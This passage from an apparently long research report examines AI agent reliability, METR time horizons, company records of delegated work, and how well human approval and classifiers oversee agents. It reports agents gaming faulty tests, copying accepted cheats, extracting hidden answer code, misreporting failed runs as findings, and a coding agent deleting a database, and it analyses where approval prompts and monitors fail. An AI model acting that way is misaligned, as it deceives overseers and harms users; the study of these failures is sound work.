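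Progress also looks different on this measure than on Princeton's. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, the single-try score rose by 8 points and the sixteen-try score by 24. Near the top of the scale, removing a few errors lets many more families pass, so reliability appears to improve faster than accuracy. Kelly and colleagues count only correct answers as consistent, while Rabanser and colleagues try to remove the effect of the success rate from their measure, so any claim that reliability lags or leads accuracy should specify the measure used.

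The exam tested models that had no tools and gave one reply to each question, so the results cannot show whether an agent would notice a mistake later in a task or make a wrong payment because of it. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday requests. About 73% of wrong answers involved misreading an image, which would matter more to an insurer whose agent examines photographs of damage than to a shop whose agent reads order records. More reasoning time raised Gemini 4 Carbon's sixteen-try score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

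People working alone with pen and paper correctly answered 91% of the original exam questions, below the best models' score on one try. They were not asked to answer sixteen times, so the results don't show whether people are more consistent than the models.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Both studies test one agent or model at a time. Organisations increasingly run several agents that read each other's work, so one agent's failure can cause another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents received programming problems in which one automatic test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

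Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which the software labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

These figures support Pan and colleagues' warning against treating agents' failures as independent. If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If the second agent cheated 94% of the time after seeing the first succeed, both would cheat in about 6.6% of cases, about thirteen times as often. This is a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different conditions.

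Vaid also tested why the cheating spread. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Acceptance therefore mattered, but agents also seem to have copied the cheat because it showed them a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then read the record cheated anyway. A control that rejects bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it may stop the first cheat but not later ones.

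Larger groups showed a similar pattern. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and showed every agent the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, so this comparison alone does not prove copying, but the experiments that changed only the record are strong evidence of it. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%.

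Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass. The results show that failures can spread between agents, but not how often this happens in a company's agent teams.

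### From the laboratory to a deployment

Developers can use the detailed scores to decide what to fix. Rabanser and colleagues single out consistency and the ability to recognise likely failures, which had improved least. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest working on vision, and Vaid's suggest working on the checks that determine which work other agents see. Vaid recommends that a system label code as accepted only after the code passes hidden tests. Developers can also use repeated tests to support a release, since a new version with a higher sixteen-try score has improved at something that matters to customers.

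Critics use the same results to challenge claims that rest on a single success rate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that unreliability may help explain why agents have changed the labour market less than some people expected from their benchmark scores. The Princeton group has cited its findings in response to a request for information on agent security. The evidence supports the critics' demand for repeated runs, but it gives less support to a forecast that reliability will keep lagging, because of the age of the models in the Princeton study and the way its scores work.

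Neither group can read the failure rate of a particular deployment from these tests. The Princeton team used one harness for each benchmark, and a company's own harness may handle retries better or give the agent worse tools. The airline benchmark has only 26 tasks, and researchers wrote them for a simulated airline, so they are not a random sample of a real airline's requests. Even if they were, an agent that passed every one could still fail on as many as 11% of request types, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule.

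Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have exposed the weaknesses behind several public failures before release, including one in which a coding agent from the software firm Replit deleted a company's database. They matched metrics to failures that had already happened and did not test the systems involved. A test for destructive actions might well have caught the Replit failure, but only if it had included a similar database, the same permissions and a comparable instruction.

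The researchers advise deployers to build tests from their own tasks and set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves trial. An airline could run each of last month's refund requests through its agent five times and count how often the decision changes. It would learn more about its own agent this way than from any public ranking, but it could not learn from old requests how customers will behave once they discover which stories the agent accepts.

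## Task-length trends compared with records of real work

Forecasts of how soon agents will take over long jobs are mostly based on METR's time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate. Horizons have grown so quickly that some forecasters expect agents to finish tasks that would take a person years by 2027. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google released figures on the work their own staff give to agents, and these point to much shorter tasks. The gap is partly real and partly due to differences in how METR and the companies chose tasks and counted successes.

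### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as fast as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours. Where no reliable human time exists, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate. The suite it used until November 2026 had about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long, with results that software can check.

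The agent then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, although a METR post on the statistics gives eight as typical. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR normally counts these as failures. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If p is the success rate on tasks of length t, the curve gives the odds of success as

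p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, which links to METR's report. At 80%, the term in brackets equals 1/4, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), and β is about 0.81. At that slope, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. At 99%, the term in brackets is 1/99, and the horizon is roughly half a minute.

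| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon on METR's curve | GPT-5's horizon with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |

The last column uses Ord's half-life model, which predicts that GPT-5 can complete tasks almost twice as long at an 80% success rate as METR's results support. The figures in the bottom row are extrapolations.

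### METR's own cautions

A two-hour horizon expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a person would need, not the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A company also cannot assume that an agent with a two-hour horizon will succeed at every shorter job. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR notes that the people it timed knew little about each task beforehand, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the system may need far less time.

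Horizons also vary with the kind of work. Around the end of 2025, one of the original study's main authors wrote in a METR post that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The author also warned that automatically graded tests tend to overstate agents' abilities, because developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. Agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

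Estimates of long time horizons are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite had few very long tasks, and the times assigned to those were more often guesses. Since May 2026, METR has marked any estimate above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

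A few failures on easy tasks can substantially change both the 50% and 80% time horizons. A METR analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The original failures had flattened the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. The 80% horizon depends on the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon, though a deployer may take it for a separate, cautious measurement.

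The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

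METR does not publish 99% horizons. A METR author estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which agrees with the 3/n rule. It would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% had wrong answer keys, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Cheating can distort a result even more than the choice of curve. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures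 a robust measurement. The lowest is probably the most useful to a deployer, because a real job has no hidden answer to find and an agent that exploits a faulty check hasn't done the work. That figure may still understate what the model could do without cheating.

### The November 2026 update

By the autumn, the old task suite was too easy to measure the best models well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

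AI models continued to improve at tasks with a checkable answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would grow about tenfold in a year. It would grow three- to fourfold at the long-run rate in METR's earlier data, which is one doubling every six or seven months.

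The models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two kinds of task, and METR's own researchers judged the designs, so the results don't give a failure rate for judgement in general. They fit what is known about training, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to appear. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the Princeton reliability study, told MIT Technology Review that the more creative evaluations were a welcome change and that the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

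### Records of delegated work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks the company's researchers give them in their daily work. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

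OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's main estimates. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. A manager who knew only the average success rate would delegate too little monitoring and too much of the work on serving code.

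OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March does not show how much the agents themselves improved. Such a change could hide an improvement or create the appearance of one. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give it equal numbers of each. Its success rate is 50%. A better agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, so researchers give it more hard tasks. If four-fifths of its tasks are now hard, its success rate is still 50%. But if researchers learn what an agent is bad at and stop assigning it those tasks, its success rate will rise even if the agent has not changed.

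*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported a Google DeepMind count in which about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The figure shows how rarely agents work entirely alone at Google, which matters to an operations engineer who is planning staff. It is not a failure rate, and it gives critics little basis for calling the code bad. An engineer who gives an agent one hint and then accepts its work has steered it, and the change may be excellent.

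The research group Epoch AI tried agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% is not a success rate. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check that only confirmed the experiment had run and produced a report could have passed this work.

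Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and still none met the employee standard. The choice of tasks contributes to this result, however. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents do well, the remaining ones will always make agents look unready.

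| Evidence | Who chose the tasks | What it counts | How it treats human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | Researchers building a test | Runs that pass an automatic check | Nobody helps |
| OpenAI's records | Researchers delegating their own work | Tasks that a classifier judges successful | The 46% and 35% exclude tasks with an intervention |
| Google's records | Staff changing the company's code | Code changes that involved a person | Help is what the figure measures |
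| Epoch AI's test | Staff picking typical work | Requirements that the work meets | Staff grade the work as the agent delivers it |

### Naam's comparison at 80% success

The writer Naam (2026) compared the forecasts with the companies' data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Where METR had not measured a model's horizon, Naam estimated it from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates models on their results across many benchmarks. He compared these estimates with the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company. For matching models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizon forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, was more than 110 times each company's figure.

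Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' need for tasks that a machine can grade, which favours clearly defined work over the messier work of a real job. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

The ratio depends on which models are compared. Naam extrapolated that the best horizon available anywhere on 1 September was 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are fairer because they compare a model's benchmark results with the same model's record at work.

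The choice of 80% matters as well. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published shares shows why. Treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and fit METR's formula to them:

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, finished without intervention | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours, finished without intervention | 13% | 35% |
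| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 that Naam's ratios imply, and it has barely changed since March, which supports his claim of slow growth. But the 50% horizon more than doubled over the same seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is not far behind METR's trend. The 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the data from just two points, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, the same records can support a conclusion of rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on which success rate a reader considers.

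### How much of the gap is real

Naam responds to the objections that the ECI may not be the right index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he uses, and that some tasks in company records may be impossible.

The ECI does not measure task length, so an error in converting it to task length would affect every ratio. METR's November result allows a rough check. If "about a working week" means 40 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is still about five and a half times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, then GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a little over seven hours. That is about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's 33. The objection is stronger against the 26.7-hour estimate, which would imply a 50% horizon of more than three working weeks if the gap between the two horizons is the same.

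Anthropic publishes less about its internal work than OpenAI does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. A company's rate of progress doesn't show how often its agents finish a delegated task, so this evidence can neither confirm nor rule out a gap between benchmark results and real work. Even if Anthropic's models were better, that would not explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse in OpenAI's internal work than their benchmark scores suggest, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 only tied with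 GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's work tasks.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for Naam's ratios. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and people have completed most of them. A researcher at OpenAI may ask an agent to get an unworkable idea to work or to find a bug that doesn't exist. Even a small share of such requests would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. On GPT-5's curve, if 10% of tasks were impossible at every length, the agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would drop from 25 minutes to 11. If 19% were impossible, the horizon would be about 40 times shorter than if all tasks were possible, which would more than account for Naam's 33-fold ratio for OpenAI. If 20% were impossible, an agent would have to complete every possible task to reach 80% at any length.

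The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. If 19% of tasks were impossible, GPT-5's would fall only from 137 minutes to about 76. This makes 50% the better success rate for comparing benchmarks with records of real work. The gap at that rate is still large: OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of 2.2 hours, against roughly 40 hours on METR's tasks. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have finished about 57% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% of the longer ones. The horizon would then be about four hours, still only about a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks.

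Other differences probably shrink the gap further. An interruption counts as an intervention even if the agent was doing well and the researcher had changed her mind. OpenAI's time estimates may also assume someone who knows the company's code, whereas METR's times come from newcomers, so a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as a longer one at METR. These effects are hard to quantify, but a single estimate of the gap would be nearer ten than 33, with wide uncertainty.

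Comparisons within one source are more reliable. METR can rank two models that attempted the same tasks, as long as neither cheats much or is too capable for the suite's longest tasks to measure. OpenAI's 79% and 25% come from the same weeks and the same method, so they are good evidence that its agents are more dependable at monitoring than at serving code, even though the tasks in the two groups may differ in length. Its comparison of March with October is weaker because the tasks may have changed. Google's 88% is not comparable with any of these figures.

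Developers and critics therefore have less to dispute than the ratios suggest. Developers can cite a week-long horizon as evidence that agents can solve long, well-specified software problems, while critics can cite the 46% as evidence that agents still often need help with an afternoon's ordinary research work. Neither figure measures how much effort that help took, though METR's studies of developer speed come closer to addressing this.

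OpenAI could distinguish improvements in its agents from changes in how researchers delegate work by giving its newest agents a fixed sample of the tasks researchers assigned in March. If staff also attempted a random selection of the tasks the agents failed, the company could estimate how many of the failed tasks a person could have completed. A deployer with records of a few hundred old jobs can do both, and it may already know which of those jobs its staff finished and how long they took.

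## How well people judge and supervise agents

METR's experiments on software developers compare the total time a job takes with and without AI, so they include human effort missing from OpenAI's and Google's records, such as time spent writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes. In the first experiment, developers could not tell whether AI was speeding them up, so an organisation that asks its staff whether an agent is useful may get sincere but wrong answers.

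### Felt and measured speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. The researchers defined the effect as

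change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI tools to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and after the study they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Measured across 246 tasks, the work took 19% longer with the tools. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

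At the average effect, a job that takes an hour without AI would take 71 minutes with it. A developer who believed that AI had saved a fifth of the time would conclude that the job would have taken 89 minutes without it. Nobody did the same job twice, so nobody could directly compare the times with and without AI. The measured times came from the developers' own logs, so their overall impression contradicted their own records.

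The slowdown is a dated result, because the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations old. Willison noted that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor before and argued that such tools take longer to learn than people expect. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience got faster. The reanalysis *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if such trials vary as much as medical and economic ones do, a repeat could have found anything from a 55% decrease in task time to a 193% increase.

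Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its developer productivity experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results that lean towards a speed-up from AI, but the researchers consider them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed the developers and tasks that probably gained most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task took.

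| METR's evidence | What people estimated | What METR measured |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers, with and without AI | 20% less time | 19% more time (interval: 2% to 39% more) |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | – | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | – | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Early 2026, survey of 349 technical workers | Three times the speed | – |
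| November 2026, Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.6 | – | 1.8 times the speed |

The last row comes from a pilot in which no one had to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to make the same program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned models. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covers one task and cannot show how either model compares with no AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a broader but more tentative METR estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's model development. The 2025 trial's finding that AI slows programmers down is now outdated.

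Newer evidence has not overturned METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, but the evidence for it is thin. METR knows of no other study that both timed people and asked them to estimate their own speed. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and found indirect signs that people still overestimate their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed in two or more answers that the value of their work had increased at least tenfold. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and judged that both had overstated the increase.

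People may be better at telling which jobs suit AI than at estimating how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the late-2025 tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. A manager could reasonably let staff choose which jobs to delegate and still time a sample of those jobs before paying for more agents.

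### Trust grows with use

Developers also decide how closely to watch an agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined these decisions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At that time Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch the requests off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more used it in over 40%.

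Experienced users also interrupted more, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9% according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has switched approval off can only interrupt. As more people switch approval off, interruptions would therefore rise even if they watched the agent as closely as before.

In Anthropic's interpretation, agents could handle more freedom than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest stretches grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had.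 Anthropic also cites METR's time horizon for its best model, then about five hours, but a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended.

The rival interpretation is that people grow complacent. A separate Anthropic study of coding skills cites research in which people who used AI became less engaged with their work and put less effort into it. An uneventful record does justify some trust. By the 3/n rule, 50 sessions without a serious failure suggest a failure rate below about 6% per session, and 750 suggest one below 0.4%. But the calculation only works if the user would have noticed a failure, and a complacent user may not.

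Some of the rise may have other causes. People who dislike an agent rarely reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group contains a larger share of people who trusted it from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that some users were changing a default setting to suit themselves, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

To tell trust from complacency, Anthropic would need to know what happened in the sessions that went wrong. If experienced users are supervising well, they should interrupt a larger share of those sessions than new users do, and suffer no more damage on comparable tasks. If they are complacent, they should miss more of those sessions, even while interrupting more often overall. Following the same people over several months would keep the comparison from being skewed by which users stay. A more direct test would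 be to plant harmless errors in the agent's work for both groups and count how many each group catches.

### Approval prompts as a control

Many firms say they require human approval of agents' actions, and some laws demand some form of human oversight. The largest test of whether human approval works comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) replaces most of the approval prompts. Claude Code's users had been approving 97% of those prompts.

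A high approval rate does not by itself prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Researchers can only find out whether people notice dangerous commands by including some in a test.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest follows by subtraction:

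| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the human check alongside the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so the two checks do not fail independently.

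The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, so some of the decline may reflect differences between the people who reached 50 prompts and those who did not. Still, psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. Later experiments on automated cockpits found automation bias, a related tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. People are especially poor at catching the failures of a machine that is nearly always right, so a more reliable agent can make its supervisor less effective.

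The 13.6% may not apply to every reviewer. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer guarding a live database would probably look harder. The 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifier wrongly blocks actions, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

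In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. An independent stress test of an earlier version found far more misses on ambiguous cases like these. The August result is weak evidence about such cases because the testers used clearly dangerous commands.

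Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It sells Claude Code, and it published the test results in the same article that announced auto mode as the coming default on several plans. It says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also commissioned the test and chose how to measure success. None of this makes the counts wrong, and the choice of commands alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 13.6% to 89%. The article's other comparison is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

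Routine approval can also take a lot of time for each dangerous command it stops. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer spends ten seconds on each prompt. Reading 1,000 prompts would take nearly three hours, and at the testers' catch rate the developer would spend about 20 hours to stop each dangerous command. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands through without a prompt, and most of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. If a governance department records "human approval: yes" for a team with such broad rules, it is recording a control that the team has largely switched off.

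Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Many of the plan rejections were probably about preferences, not safety, so the two figures do not measure the same skill, but they do show that people read plans. A plan arrives before the work starts and describes something the user cares about, whereas a single command halfway through a job interrupts the user and often makes little sense out of context.

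### Deferring to the agent on judgement calls

Reading carefully does not guarantee an independent decision either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advice programme for farms with the help of Claude Code. The analysts had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for its assigned option, and the analysts did not know about the assignment.

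Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade article, analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed.

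Older research on automation bias mostly counts how often people accept a wrong answer or overrule a right one. Here neither option was wrong, so a reviewer looking for errors would have found none, but the choices still mattered. The coin flips had no statistically clear direct effect on whether analysts recommended expanding or ending the programme. In an exploratory analysis, however, the four assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82% of those recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

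An analyst who has seen the agent write better code than her own has some reason to trust it on method. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws of method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and the AI-assisted analyses took 65 minutes instead of 90. The danger is greater for an organisation that treats several analysts' agreement as independent confirmation. When it was assigned no position, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten analysts who consult it may therefore agree because they all heard the same argument, and the agent's consistency, though usually desirable, makes this more likely.

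The study probably overstates an ordinary agent's influence, because the researchers had told the agent they tested to take sides. The study used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

### When human review works

Review is more likely to catch mistakes when a person makes fewer and larger decisions about work they understand. In the projects in METR's 2025 trial, for example, another programmer who knew the project usually reviewed each finished change before it went in, and Becker and colleagues note that the accepted changes rarely contained mistakes. This kind of review is slow, and because it happens before a change takes effect, it suits code better than an agent that is already talking to customers.

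Knowledge of the subject also helps, at least where there is a right answer. An Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that people with expertise in the subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. But in the trial with the analysts, neither research experience nor education reliably reduced deference. KIberblick recommends that people write down their own leaning before they consult the agent, and that they ask it for the best case against its proposal. Both steps are easy and could plausibly help, but the trial did not test them.

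Software can also reduce the number of actions a person has to review. If an agent took 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, a classifier that performed as Anthropic's did in March would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. About one in six of the actions sent to the reviewer would then be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, which should make it easier to stay alert. But about two dangerous actions would go through unreviewed, so this arrangement is unsuitable where a single mistake could be ruinous. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes Claude makes to live systems.

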